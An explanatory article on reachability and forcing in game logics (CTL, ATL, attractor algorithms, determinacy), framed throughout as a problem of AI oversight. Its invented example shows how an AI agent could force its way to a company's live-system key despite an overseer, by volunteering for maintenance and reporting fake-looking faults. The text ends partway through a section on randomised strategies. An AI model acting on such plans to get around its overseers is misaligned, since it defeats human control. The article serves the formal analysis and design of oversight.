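# Existential and strategic reachability: can an AI agent reach a dangerous state, and can it force one?

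## What is the difference between reaching a state and forcing it?

Reachability is the question of which situations a system can get into from the one it starts in. It is one of the basic questions of computer science. Engineers ask it about circuits, network protocols and railway signals, usually because they want to rule out a particular situation, such as two trains on one stretch of track. The same question now comes up for AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that take a series of actions on their own, such as running commands on a computer. An evaluator picks a situation that the agent must never bring about, called the dangerous state (D for short), and wants to know whether the agent can reach it.

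An agent "can" reach a dangerous state D in two senses. The weaker sense, existential reachability, means that some course of events ends in D, no matter who makes the choices along the way. It holds even if the only such course of events includes an employee handing over a password. The stronger sense is strategic reachability, also called forcing, which means that the agent has a plan that reaches D whatever everybody else does. Both have exact definitions in logics that computer scientists developed for checking hardware and software.

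### States, runs and open systems

A model in this tradition is a graph. Each node is a state, which is a snapshot of the whole situation at the level of detail the modeller has chosen, and each arrow is a possible step from one state to the next. A run is an infinite path through the graph. A final state has an arrow only to itself, so a run that reaches one stays there forever. Model checking means automatically testing whether the graph satisfies a given formula.

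The older theory relies mainly on two formulas from computation tree logic (CTL), a logic introduced in the early 1980s for statements about branching futures. EF D is true at a state if at least one run from that state reaches D, and AF D is true if every run does. E stands for "there exists a run", A for "all runs", and F for "now or sometime in the future".

EF and AF are enough for a closed system, one that runs by itself with nobody outside it making choices. But Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002) observe in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* that most real components are open systems, where what happens depends on both the system and its environment. Where the graph of an open system branches, sometimes the system picks the branch and sometimes the environment does. Neither EF nor AF can express whether the system can guarantee a result through its own choices, whatever the environment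 chooses.

An AI agent is an open system in this sense. Its environment is everything in the model whose choices the agent does not make. This includes other agents, chance, and the overseer, which is the people and programs that try to keep the agent out of D.

### The agent and the key

In an invented example, a company lets an AI agent work on its computers. The dangerous state is the one where the agent holds the key to the company's live systems. The agent picks the next step in states A0, A1 and A2, and the overseer picks it in O1, O2 and O3.

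| State | Situation | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | The agent sits in an isolated workspace | O1 (it asks openly for the key) or O2 (it volunteers for maintenance work) |
| O1 | A request for the key is waiting | D (the overseer grants it) or S (the overseer refuses and shuts the agent down) |
| O2 | An offer to do maintenance is waiting | A1 (the overseer assigns the deployment machine) or A2 (the overseer assigns the backup machine) |
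| A1 | The agent is on the deployment machine, where the key lies in a readable file | D (it copies the key) or A0 (it hands the job back) |
| A2 | The agent is on the backup machine, which has no key | O1 (it asks openly for the key) or O3 (it reports a fault it cannot repair from there) |
| O3 | A fault report is waiting | D (the overseer sends the key for the repair) or A1 (the overseer moves the agent to the deployment machine) |
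| D | The agent holds the key | D |
| S | The agent is shut down for good | S |

This is version 1, in which company rules require the overseer to accept every offer of maintenance, so O2 has only the two exits in the table. The only change in version 2 is an added arrow from O2 to S, which means the overseer may suspend the agent instead of assigning it a machine.

D is existentially reachable from A0 in both versions. The shortest run is A0, O1, D, in which the agent asks for the key and the overseer grants it. This run depends on the overseer granting the key, which a sensible overseer would not do, but EF D is still true because the run is in the graph.

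From A0, the agent can force D in version 1 but not in version 2. In version 1, it volunteers for maintenance. If it lands on the deployment machine, it copies the key. If it lands on the backup machine, it reports a fault, and the overseer then either sends the key or moves the agent to the deployment machine, where it copies the key. This plan doesn't depend on the overseer making a mistake, because every option the overseer has leads to D. In version 2, the plan fails because the overseer can respond to the offer by suspending the agent. The agent's only other opening move is to ask openly, and the overseer can respond to that with a shutdown.

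Adding an arrow never removes a run, so giving the overseer more ways to stop the agent never turns EF D from true to false. An evaluator who measured safety by existential reachability alone would get the same result for versions 1 and 2, even though the change between them is the kind a safety team would want credit for.

### Strategies and what they leave open

The plan in version 1 is a strategy. The general definition of a strategy uses a game structure, which Alur and colleagues define as having finitely many states and k players, each with at least one move in every state. In each step, all the players choose a move at once. The current state q and the chosen moves j1, …, jk together determine exactly one next state, δ(q, j1, …, jk). The key example is a turn-based game structure, a simpler kind in which at most one player has a real choice in any state. Since every player must always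 have a move, a game that is over needs a dummy move. Li and Ju (2024) discuss this requirement in *A minimal coalition logic*, along with the natural solution, a single action of doing nothing. D and S in the table work this way.

A player's strategy is a function that gives a move for every finite sequence of states the game may have passed through so far. *Robust Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2023) writes this as f: St⁺ → Ac, from nonempty sequences of states to actions. The player's choice can depend on the entire history. The winning strategy in version 1 uses only the current state, moving from A0 to O2, from A2 to O3, and from A1 to D. Alur and colleagues note that such memory-free strategies always suffice when the goal is just to reach a state in a game of this kind.

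Now let A be a coalition, a set of players who choose their strategies together. Once each member has a strategy, some runs drop out and others remain possible. The outcome set contains every run from the starting state in which the members of A follow their strategies and everybody else moves in any way the graph permits. For the three instructions above, the outcome set in version 1 has exactly three members:

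- A0, O2, A1, D
- A0, O2, A2, O3, D
- A0, O2, A2, O3, A1, D

All three runs end in D. In version 2, the same instructions also allow a fourth run, A0, O2, S. Because that one run ends in S, the strategy does not force D.

The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F D is true at a state if the members of A have strategies such that every run in the resulting outcome set reaches D at some point. ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ is the central operator of alternating-time temporal logic (ATL). Strategic reachability of D by a single agent is written ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F D. The agent's strategy is fixed first, so the same strategy must reach D in every run of the outcome set. *Featured Games* (2020) gives an equivalent definition for two players that refers to the opponent's strategies explicitly. Player 1 wins if it has a strategy θ1 such that, for every opposing strategy θ2, the one run that θ1 and θ2 produce together reaches the target.

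A forcing strategy is a fact about the options in the model, so it can exist even if the agent has not found it or does not want to use it. Li and Ju stress that they call actions available in an "ontic" sense, meaning that the coalition may not know about an available action, may not want to perform it, or may break the law by performing it. The same is true of ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F D. In version 1, the formula is true even if the agent has never thought of volunteering for maintenance and has no interest in the key.

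### One operator, from all players to none

EF and AF turn out to be the two extreme cases of ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F.

The largest coalition contains every player. Once all of them have strategies, the outcome set contains a single run. So ⟨⟨all players⟩⟩F D is true if the players can jointly steer the game along some run that reaches D. They can steer it along any run in the graph, even one that returns to a state and leaves it by a different arrow the next time, because strategies may depend on history. Hence ⟨⟨all players⟩⟩F D is equivalent to EF D.

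An empty coalition has no strategies to choose, so its outcome set contains all runs. ⟨⟨no player⟩⟩F D is therefore true if every run reaches D, which is the meaning of AF D. A model with a single player has only two coalitions, the empty one and the one containing that player, which is why Alur and colleagues can say that ATL over such models is CTL. *Playing to Learn, or to Keep Secret* (2023) also introduces ATL through CTL, by replacing the path quantifiers E and A with the coalition operator ⟨⟨A⟩⟩.

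Between the extremes, enlarging the coalition only makes the claim easier to satisfy. Suppose the agent alone can force D, and another player joins it. The newcomer may adopt any strategy whatever. Its choice can remove runs from the outcome set but cannot add any, and all the runs in the set reached D already. Li and Ju call this principle monotonicity of coalitions. They also keep it as an axiom in their own logic, which they designed to be as weak as possible and from which they threw out three standard assumptions about games. For the agent it yields a chain:

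AF D ⇒ ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F D ⇒ EF D

If D is inevitable, the agent can force it by doing anything, and if the agent can force it, some run reaches it. Evaluating every coalition at A0 in the key example shows that neither implication holds in reverse.

| Coalition | Claim at A0 | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent and overseer | EF D | true | true |
| agent | ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F D | true | false |
| overseer | ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩F D | true | true |
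| nobody | AF D | false | false |

The overseer's row shows that in both versions the overseer can force D by itself. If it grants every open request, sends every volunteer to the backup machine and answers every fault report with the key, the agent cannot avoid ending up with the key. In version 2, then, the truth of EF D from A0 reflects what the overseer could do wrong, and it is a poor measure of the agent's power. It is still worth knowing, because real overseers do make mistakes.

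A proof that EF D is false also rules out forcing, since no coalition can force a state that no run reaches. But if EF D is true, whether a given coalition can force D remains an open question.

Equating EF with ⟨⟨all players⟩⟩F assumes that once all players have moved, only one next state is possible. Li and Ju doubt that this always holds. In one of their examples, two agents throw dice at the same time and the higher number wins. The first agent may win, but no joint action of the two guarantees it. If dice are not a player, a state can be possible even though the full coalition cannot bring it about, and Li and Ju show that the corresponding principle fails in their more general models. The usual repair, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logics for Analyzing Games* (2019) recommends for most cases, is to add Nature as a player who rolls the dice. Li and Ju report Sergot's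 objection that if two people throw a vase out of a window and it breaks, it is strange to think that nature did something to contribute. The objection has some force as metaphysics, but the extra player does no harm as a formal device, and the equation holds again once chance is counted as part of the environment. Forcing then becomes a very strict notion, because a plan that fails on a single improbable roll of the dice no longer counts as forcing.

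### Help and resistance

Alur and colleagues say that EF expresses "collaborative possibility" and ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F expresses "adversarial possibility". Their example is a protocol for sharing memory among several processors. The designers wanted no processor to be permanently shut out of a memory cell, and they wrote this in CTL as the requirement that, from every reachable state, there is a run on which processor a eventually reads and a run on which it eventually writes. That formula guarantees only that the processors could cooperate to let a in. The designers meant that a can get access no matter what the others do, and expressing this requires replacing E with ⟨⟨a⟩⟩.

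In this case everybody wants to reach the state, and the collaborative reading is too weak to be reassuring. For a dangerous state D, the collaborative reading is the cautious one, since it flags every run to D, including those where the overseer opens the door. The adversarial reading flags D only when the agent can reach it despite any resistance. Neither reading is wrong, but an evaluator who reports only that "the agent can reach D" hasn't told readers whether anyone could stop it.

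A second example in the same paper closely resembles an oversight problem. A train outside a railway gate may request entry, and a controller may grant the request, deny it or postpone the decision. If the controller grants the request, the train may enter. From the starting state, the train enters the gate on at least one run, and the train and the controller can bring this about together. The train cannot force entry alone, because the controller may deny every request. After a grant, however, the train can enter in one move. What a player can force depends on the current state, so a claim about forcing must specify a starting state.

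The two notions also differ in whether a result about a component carries over to a larger system that contains it. Alur and colleagues point out that ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F D carries over, but EF D may not. A strategy that forces D works against everything the environment might do, and the other parts of the larger system only restrict what the environment does. An existential result may depend on environment behaviour that never occurs in the real surroundings. It is attractive for AI agents that strategic results carry over, but they do so only if the modelled environment had at least all the options that the real one has. In Version 2, for example, someone who modelled the company without its power to suspend would wrongly conclude that the agent can force D.

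A complete list of a system's runs is not enough to determine what a player can force. Alur and colleagues describe a process that controls a variable x and an environment that sets a variable y. The process can switch x from false to true but not back. In one model, the environment must choose y without seeing what the process does to x in the same step. In the other, its choice can depend on what the process does, so one of its moves is "give y the same value as x". Both models have exactly the same runs, so every EF claim has the same truth value in both. But the environment can keep x and y equal at all times only in the second model. An overseer has this extra power if it sees an agent's action before choosing a response, but not if it must choose at the same moment.

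### Forcing as "there is" and "for every"

The words "there is" and "for every" can also express the difference between reaching a state and forcing it, without mentioning strategies. Logicians have long treated these words as moves in a game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games* traces the idea to Leon Henkin in the late 1950s and, before him, to a lecture by C. S. Peirce in 1898. To evaluate "for every x there is a y such that R(x, y)", a player called ∀ picks an object for x, and then a player called ∃, who has seen the choice, picks one for y. Player ∃ wins if R holds between the two objects. The sentence is true exactly when ∃ has a winning strategy, which here is a function that gives a suitable y for each x.

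The same holds for longer alternations. A quantified Boolean formula is a string of quantifiers over true-or-false variables, followed by a condition on those variables. *Backdoors for Quantified Boolean Formulas* (2026) restates the standard result that such a formula is true if and only if the existential player has a winning strategy. If we draw the strategy as a tree, it has one branch wherever the existential player chooses, because the strategy fixes that choice, and two wherever the universal player chooses, because the strategy must cover both values.

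Now write a1, a2, … for the agent's moves and o1, o2, … for the overseer's replies. That the agent can force D within n rounds means:

∃a1 ∀o1 ∃a2 ∀o2 … ∃an ∀on : the game has reached D

That D is existentially reachable within n rounds means:

∃a1 ∃o1 ∃a2 ∃o2 … ∃an ∃on : the game has reached D

The two formulas differ only in the quantifiers on the overseer's replies. In version 1 the upper formula is true for three rounds. There is a move (volunteer) such that for every reply (deployment machine or backup machine) there is a move (copy the key, or report a fault) such that for every reply (the key, or a transfer) there is a move after which the agent has the key. If the agent gets the key sooner, the remaining moves are idle. In version 2 the upper formula fails at the first "for every", because one of the replies is now a suspension, after which no move gets the agent the key. The lower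 formula is true in both versions after a single round, because there is a request and there is a reply that grants it.

A finite number of rounds is enough to check whether the agent can force D. If the agent can force D in a finite turn-based game, it can do so with a memory-free strategy, which chooses each move from the current state alone. Under such a strategy, no run can visit the same state twice before reaching D, because the overseer could then repeat the loop forever. The agent therefore reaches D in fewer steps than the graph has states. In the key example, the limit is seven steps, and the longest run under the winning strategy takes five.

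Several "there is" claims in a row, with no "for every" between them, amount to the single claim that there is a run. One path through the graph is therefore enough to prove existential reachability. Proving that the agent can force a state requires a tree with one branch at each of the agent's states and a branch for every possible reply at each of the overseer's states.

Jaakko Hintikka, who did much to develop these games, suggested thinking of the universal player, ∀, as a hostile Nature. *Logic and Games* calls this story unconvincing because Nature's motivation is irrelevant. The same applies to an overseer, since "for every reply" in the formula assumes nothing about whether the overseer is careless or brilliant, or has noticed the agent at all. A forcing strategy works against any of these overseers, provided that the model includes every reply they could give.

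## How are the reachable and the forceable states computed?

The key example is small enough to solve by eye, but a model with a million states needs an algorithm. For both reachability and forceability, the standard algorithm works backwards from D. It collects the states from which D is one step away, then the states one step behind those, and so on until it finds no new states. The result is the complete set of states from which D is reachable, or forceable, so a single run covers every possible starting state.

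### Searching backwards from D

For existential reachability, the search repeatedly adds every state that has at least one arrow into the set collected so far, no matter who moves there. In version 1 of the key example, the search first adds O1, A1 and O3, which each have an arrow to D. In the second round it adds A0 and A2, which have arrows to O1, and O2, which has an arrow to A1. It never adds S, whose only arrow leads back to itself, so it ends with seven of the eight states. Version 2 gives the same seven, because its extra arrow runs from O2 to S and O2 still has its arrow to A1.

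For forcing, the rule depends on whose turn it is:

- An agent state joins if at least one of its arrows leads into the set, because the agent can take that arrow.
- An overseer state joins only if all of its arrows lead into the set, because otherwise the overseer can take one that doesn't.

The result is the agent's attractor to D, the set of states from which the agent can force the game into D. *Generalised Reachability Games* (2026) traces the notion to work by Zermelo in 1913 and Zielonka in 1998. Chatterjee (2008), in *Linear Time Algorithm for Weak Parity Games*, defines it through a sequence of growing sets. If E(s) is the set of states to which s has an arrow, then:

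R₀ = {D}

Rᵢ₊₁ = Rᵢ ∪ {agent states s with E(s) ∩ Rᵢ ≠ ∅} ∪ {overseer states s with E(s) ⊆ Rᵢ}

The attractor is the union of all these sets. In version 1, each round adds exactly one state:

1. A1 joins because the agent can copy the key there.
2. O3 joins because the overseer can only send the key (D) or move the agent to the deployment machine (A1).
3. A2 joins because the agent can report a fault and so reach O3.
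4. O2 joins because both machines the overseer could assign are now in the set.
5. A0 joins because the agent can volunteer for maintenance.

O1 is never added, because a refusal there leads to S. The attractor contains six of the eight states. In version 2, the first three rounds are the same, but O2 now has an arrow to S, so it is not added. A0 then has no arrow into the set, so it is not added either. The search stops with four states, D, A1, O3 and A2, which no longer include the agent's starting point.

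When there are several dangerous states, the search for states from which the agent can force one of them has to start from all of them at once. *Generalised Reachability Games* describes a game in which one player can guarantee a visit to one of several targets but not to any particular one, because the opponent decides which it will be. Separate searches from each target would miss this guarantee. For existential reachability, searching from each dangerous state separately and merging the results gives the same answer as searching from all of them together.

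### Counting arrows

A program that followed the definition literally would re-examine every remaining state in every round, but Chatterjee describes a way to avoid this. Each state has a counter for how many of its arrows lead into the set. When a state t joins, the program adds one to the counters of only those states with an arrow to t. An agent state joins as soon as its counter is above zero, and an overseer state joins when its counter equals the number of its arrows.

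```
attractor(D):
    count[s] := 0 for every state s
    set := {D};  queue := [D]
    while queue is not empty:
        take the first state t from queue
        for every arrow s → t with s not in set:
            count[s] := count[s] + 1
            if s is an agent state
               or count[s] = number of arrows leaving s:
                add s to set and to the end of queue
    return set
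```

Without the counter and the "if" condition, every such s joins at once, and the result is the existential search. The table shows the steps of the attractor search in both versions.

| State taken from the queue | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| D | A1 joins; O1 has 1 of 2 arrows, O3 has 1 of 2 | the same |
| A1 | O3 has 2 of 2 and joins; O2 has 1 of 2 | O3 has 2 of 2 and joins; O2 has 1 of 3 |
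| O3 | A2 joins | A2 joins |
| A2 | O2 has 2 of 2 and joins | O2 has 2 of 3 and stays out; the queue is empty |
| O2 | A0 joins | |
| A0 | nothing new; the queue is empty | |

The program handles each arrow at most once, so its running time grows linearly with the number of arrows. Chatterjee's bound is slightly tighter because it doesn't count arrows that end outside the attractor. In version 1, nine of the 14 arrows start outside D and end in the attractor. *Featured Games* gives a bound for attractor computation that is quadratic in the number of states. The two bounds agree when almost every state has an arrow to almost every other, but the linear bound is much better when there are few arrows. Version 1 has 14 of the 64 arrows that its eight states could have.

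Alur and colleagues describe each state by the values of true-or-false variables and store a whole set of states as one formula, rather than listing the states one by one. Each round computes a new formula from the old one. A state where the agent moves satisfies the new formula if at least one next state is in the old set, and a state where the overseer moves satisfies it if every next state is. The rest of the procedure is the same one that CTL model checkers already used, and the tool MOCHA implements the game version.

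### Why the smallest set is the right one

Both searches stop when another round would change nothing, so each ends at a fixed point of its rule. Write ○ for "in the next state" and μZ for "the smallest set Z that equals what follows". The two results are then:

EF D = μZ. (D ∨ E○Z)

⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F D = μZ. (D ∨ ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩○Z)

According to the second line, the forceable states form the smallest set that consists of D and all states from which the agent can ensure that the next state is also in the set. Without the word "smallest", the set of all eight states would also qualify, because the next state is always one of the eight. S would then count as a state from which the agent can force D, merely because S leads to S. A search that starts from D alone never adds a state for such a circular reason.

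### Reading off both players' strategies

The search also produces the agent's strategy. A state's rank is the round in which it joins the attractor. In version 1, D has rank 0, A1 has 1, O3 has 2, A2 has 3, O2 has 4 and A0 has 5. At each of its own states in the attractor, the agent moves to a state of lower rank, which must exist because the agent's state could not have joined without one. At an overseer state in the attractor, every arrow leads to a state of lower rank. The rank therefore falls with every step, whatever the overseer does, until it reaches 0. This gives the memoryless strategy from the key example, and the rank of A0 is the number of steps in the strategy's longest run.

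Staying inside the attractor would not be enough to get the key. At A1 the agent could hand the job back and return to A0, which is also in the attractor. If it did so every time, the run could cycle through A0, O2 and A1 forever, and the agent would never get the key even though it always could.

From any state outside the attractor, the overseer can keep the agent out of it by always choosing an arrow that stays outside. This works because, as *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) states, no agent state outside the attractor has an arrow into it, and every overseer state outside has at least one arrow that stays outside. Both facts follow from the two joining rules, because a state that violated either fact would have joined the attractor. Chatterjee calls such a set of outside states a trap for the agent.

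In version 2 the trap consists of A0, O1, O2 and S. From A0, the agent can go only to O1 or O2. The overseer's complete preventing strategy, which also requires no memory, is to refuse at O1 and suspend the agent at O2. Version 1 also has a trap, but it contains only O1 and S, so it helps the overseer only if the agent chooses to ask openly for the key.

Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues (2023), in *Games on Graphs*, call this a counter-attractor strategy. It is less restrictive than the agent's strategy, because the overseer doesn't have to make progress towards a target and so needs no ranks. If several arrows from an overseer state stay in the trap, the overseer can take any of them, and can choose differently on each visit. A company could therefore give its overseers a list of forbidden moves and leave the rest to their judgement.

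One can also compute the trap directly, as the largest set of states that excludes D and from which the overseer can always keep the next state inside the set. The search starts with every state except D and repeatedly deletes states from which the overseer can't do this. In version 2 it deletes A1, then O3, then A2, and stops. In any turn-based game, the remaining states are exactly those outside the agent's attractor.

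### When both sides move at once

The rules so far assume that each state belongs to one player. If several players move at the same time, the search needs a more general test for adding a state to the set. *Partial Solvers for Generalized Parity Games* (2019) defines the controllable predecessors of a set U as the states from which a player can ensure that the game is in U after one step. Alur and colleagues write the set of these states as Pre(A, U) for a coalition A. A state belongs to Pre(A, U) if the members of A have moves there that put the next state in U for all moves of the other players.

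Suppose two machines hold the key. The agent picks one to log into, and at the same time the overseer picks one to lock. If the agent picks the locked machine, it triggers an alarm and a shutdown.

| | Overseer locks machine 1 | Overseer locks machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tries machine 1 | S | D |
| Agent tries machine 2 | D | S |

The existential search would include this state because one cell with D is enough. The agent's attractor requires a whole row of D, since the agent chooses the row and the overseer chooses the column. Neither row qualifies, so the attractor excludes the state, although the overseer has no column free of D either. If a third machine also had the key and the overseer couldn't lock that machine, both cells in its row would be D and the attractor would include the state.

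The general search repeatedly adds Pre(A, set) to the set. In a turn-based game where A contains only the agent, this step reduces to the two rules above. If A contains all the players, the search becomes the existential search, and if A is empty, it finds the states from which D is inevitable. In both versions of the key example, the only such state is D itself.

Alur and colleagues also show how to turn simultaneous moves into turns, so that the counter method still applies. They split each simultaneous step in two. The coalition first commits to its moves, which leads to a new intermediate state, and then the other players reply. The answer stays the same even though the overseer now sees the agent's choice, because forcing already requires a single move that works against every reply. This argument is about certain success. When players may randomise and a probability of success arbitrarily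 close to one is enough, the search needs further operators, such as the one called "almost-pre" in *Bounded Rationality in Concurrent Parity Games* (2011).

### The overseer's last chance

In a turn-based game, no agent state outside the agent's attractor has an arrow into it. A run can therefore enter the attractor only on a move by the overseer, and that move is the overseer's last chance to keep the agent out of D.

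Three moves cross the boundary in version 2. The overseer can grant the key at O1, assign the deployment machine at O2, or assign the backup machine at O2. The first two are obvious mistakes, since one hands over the key and the other puts the agent next to it. The third puts the agent at A2, which is in the attractor, but it looks harmless because the backup machine has no key. The overseer acts once more, at O3, but what it does there no longer affects the outcome. A reviewer who checked only for moves that lead directly to D would miss the third move. In the railway example of Alur and colleagues, the crossing move is the grant.

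ATL can express the idea of a run that crosses the boundary by nesting one operator inside the other:

EF ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F D

The formula is true at a state if some run from that state reaches one where the agent can force D. In version 2 it is true at A0, because the agent can volunteer and the overseer can make the single mistake of assigning it a machine. Nobody can then stop the agent from forcing D.

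The nested formula, however, is true in exactly the same states as EF D, so it adds nothing as a yes-or-no test. A run that reaches D has reached the attractor, because D is part of it, and a run that reaches the attractor can continue to D. The useful information is where runs enter the attractor and how many lapses it takes to get them there.

For example, suppose in version 2 a second reviewer must confirm every grant and assignment, and may shut the agent down instead. At A0, EF D is still true and ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F D is still false. But one lapse is no longer enough to reach D, because a careful second reviewer can correct the first one's error.

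Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann (2017), in *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers*, study a controller that must keep a system within its specification while disturbances occasionally override its intended move. They define the resilience of a state as the number of disturbances it takes to defeat the controller's best strategy. Resilience is 0 where the opponent wins even without a disturbance, and 1 where the controller wins only if no disturbance occurs. They do not let the opponent decide when disturbances happen. If the agent in the key example could trigger every possible lapse of the overseer, it would in effect make all the choices, and forcing would be the same as existential reachability.

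With the overseer as the controller and its lapses as the disturbances, the computation starts by giving every state in the agent's attractor the value 0. It then alternates between two steps:

- If a lapse at an overseer state can lead to a state with value k, the overseer state gets the value k + 1, unless it already has a lower one.
- If the agent can force the game from some state into states with value k or less, that state gets the value k, unless it already has a lower one. This is another attractor computation.

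The algorithm assumes that the winner of a run does not depend on how the run began. *Optimally Resilient Strategies in Pushdown Safety Games* (2019) meets this kind of condition by making every unsafe state final. In the key example, D is already final.

In version 2, O1 and O2 have value 1 because a single lapse there crosses the boundary. A0 also has value 1, because the agent can go to either of them. With the second reviewer, the states where that reviewer decides have value 1, and O1, O2 and A0 have value 2. In version 1, A0 has value 0. The value at A0, the agent's starting point, therefore distinguishes all three designs, whereas EF D is true in all of them and ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F D is true only in version 1.

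The count allows for lapses at the worst possible moments, but it doesn't measure how likely they are. A0 would have the value 2 even if both reviewers approved whatever the agent asked for.

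## If the agent cannot force the state, can the overseer prevent it?

In version 2 of the key example, the agent cannot force D and the overseer can prevent it. These are separate claims. The first means that for each agent strategy, the overseer has at least one strategy that avoids D. The second means that a single overseer strategy avoids D whatever the agent does.

If the overseer can prevent D, the agent cannot force it. If both were possible, each side could follow its winning strategy, and the resulting run would have to both reach D and avoid it. Whether the overseer can prevent D whenever the agent cannot force it depends on the kind of game.

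### Games that one side must win

A game is determined if one side always has a winning strategy. Turn-based games in which both players see everything are determined. With G for "always", ATL can express this for every state of such a game:

¬⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F D ⇔ ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩G ¬D

The backward search from D proves that the overseer can prevent D whenever the agent cannot force it, because the search yields a forcing strategy for the agent at every state inside the agent's attractor and a preventing strategy for the overseer at every state outside it.

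The quantifiers give another view of the same fact. To deny that the agent can force D within n rounds, we negate the formula ∃a1 ∀o1 … ∃an ∀on, and the negation turns every "there is" into "for every" and vice versa:

∀a1 ∃o1 ∀a2 ∃o2 … ∀an ∃on : the game has not reached D

This formula describes an overseer strategy in which each reply may depend on the agent's moves so far. In a turn-based game, the overseer has seen those moves.

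Alur and colleagues credit determinacy for turn-based games to Büchi and Landweber (1969) and to Gurevich and Harrington (1982), whose results also cover goals more complicated than reaching a state. In a turn-based game with more than two players, the two sides are a coalition and everyone else, so if the agent cannot force D, all the other players together can prevent it. The overseer may not be able to prevent D alone if the model also contains, for example, a second AI agent that might help the first.

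In a turn-based game without chance events, choosing moves at random doesn't help the agent. *Concurrent Reachability Games* (de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2007) proves that from every state where the agent cannot force D, the overseer has a strategy that keeps the probability of D at zero, even if the agent randomizes. The highest probability of reaching D that the agent can guarantee is therefore always 1 or 0.

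### Two doors

Now suppose two doors lead to the room with the key. The agent picks a door, and at the same moment the overseer picks a door to watch. If they pick the same door, the overseer catches the agent and shuts it down. Otherwise the agent gets the key.

This is the earlier game with doors in place of the two machines. A deterministic strategy, one without random choices, is just a choice of door here, and no choice is certain to work for either side. So the agent cannot force D, the overseer cannot prevent it, and the game is not determined. Alur and colleagues describe a state with the same pattern. They distinguish what a player can "enforce" from what the opponent cannot "avoid", and here D falls only in the second category.

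Let x be a strategy for the agent, y a strategy for the overseer, and D(x, y) the statement that x and y together lead to D. Two similar formulas then make different claims:

- ∃x ∀y D(x, y): there is one agent strategy that beats every overseer strategy.
- ∀y ∃x D(x, y): for every overseer strategy there is an agent strategy that beats it.

The ∃x ∀y formula implies the ∀y ∃x formula, but not the other way round. Even if every lock has a key that opens it, there may be no single key that opens every lock. In the two-door game, only the ∀y ∃x formula is true. *Reasoning About Strategies* (Mogavero, Murano and colleagues, 2011) defines a logic with such quantifiers over strategies, in which each strategy may depend on those earlier in the formula. The ∀y ∃x formula therefore lets the agent choose as if it already knew the overseer's whole strategy.

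The negation of ∀y ∃x D(x, y) is ∃y ∀x ¬D(x, y), which means the overseer can prevent D. So in a determined game the order of the two quantifiers doesn't matter, and the agent has one strategy that beats every overseer strategy exactly when it has a winning reply to each of them.

If the doors game were played in turns, the outcome would depend on who chose first. If the agent chose first and in plain view, the overseer would watch that door and prevent D. If the overseer chose first, the agent would take the other door and force D. An agent that gets the guards' timetable is in this second situation, even though the doors and guards are the same.

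### Effectivity

Game theorists found this gap decades before anyone applied temporal logic to games. Aumann (1961), in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*, studied which payoffs a coalition can secure for its members. In the classical theory, players could pass payoffs to one another and a single number described what a coalition could achieve. Without such side payments, Aumann needed a more careful definition of "achieve". He gave two, called α-effectiveness and β-effectiveness, and showed that they differ. Applied to a set X of outcomes, they come to this:

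- A coalition is α-effective for X if it has a joint strategy that leads to an outcome in X whatever the other players do.
- A coalition is β-effective for X if, for every joint strategy of the other players, it has a reply that leads to an outcome in X.

In the two-door game, the agent is β-effective for D but not α-effective for it.

Moulin and Peleg (1982) later introduced effectivity functions to study voting in committees. An effectivity function assigns to each coalition all the sets of outcomes within which it can force the result to fall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) gives the example of the Council of the European Economic Community under the Treaty of Rome. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal from the Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes. No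 country could rule out any outcome alone, but France and Germany together could block a proposal, because the other countries had only nine votes.

A yes-or-no vote under these rules is determined, even though the countries vote simultaneously. A coalition with at least 12 votes can force adoption, and if it has fewer, the remaining countries can prevent adoption by voting no. A country that wants the proposal to pass never does better by voting no, whatever the others do. But in the door example, each side's best move depends on what the other is doing at that moment. Simultaneous moves therefore allow a game to be undetermined, but many games with simultaneous moves are determined.

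Pauly (2001), in *A Logical Framework for Coalitional Effectivity in Dynamic Procedures*, writes α-effectivity as a formula. If o gives the outcome of the players' choices, then coalition C is effective for X when:

∃σ_C ∀σ_rest : o(σ_C, σ_rest) ∈ X

Pauly calls an effectivity function maximal if C is effective for X whenever the remaining players are not effective for keeping the outcome out of X. This property expresses determinacy. For deterministic strategies, it also means that α- and β-effectivity coincide, because "the others have no strategy that avoids X" means the same as "C has a reply to each of their strategies". Every game without simultaneous moves is maximal. Each step of such a game has what Pauly calls a local dictator, one player whose choice settles what happens next. Games with simultaneous moves need not be maximal, and Pauly's counterexample is a game in which two players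 choose between two moves at the same time.

Pauly has two notions of effectivity for games that may go on forever. A coalition is totally effective for X if it can guarantee that the game ends in X. It is partially effective for X if it can guarantee that the game either ends in X or never ends. To force D, the agent must be totally effective for D. To prevent D, the overseer needs only to be partially effective for the other endings, because it also succeeds if the game goes on forever without reaching D. In a turn-based game, either the agent can force D or the overseer can prevent it, but not both.

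*Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic* (Pauly, 1999) introduced effectivity to modal logic, using ⟨C⟩φ to mean that coalition C is α-effective for φ. *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games*, also by Pauly, presents Coalition Logic, which applies this idea to games in which every combination of moves leads to a new state. The basic formula of Coalition Logic describes a single step and corresponds to ⟨⟨C⟩⟩○φ in ATL. ATL thus uses the α reading, so when ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F D is false, the agent may still have a winning reply to every overseer strategy.

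### Tossing a coin

A player that randomises chooses probabilities for its moves instead of a single move. Suppose the agent takes the left door with probability p and the overseer watches the left door with probability q. The agent reaches D if it goes left while the overseer watches the right door, or the reverse:

P(D) = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

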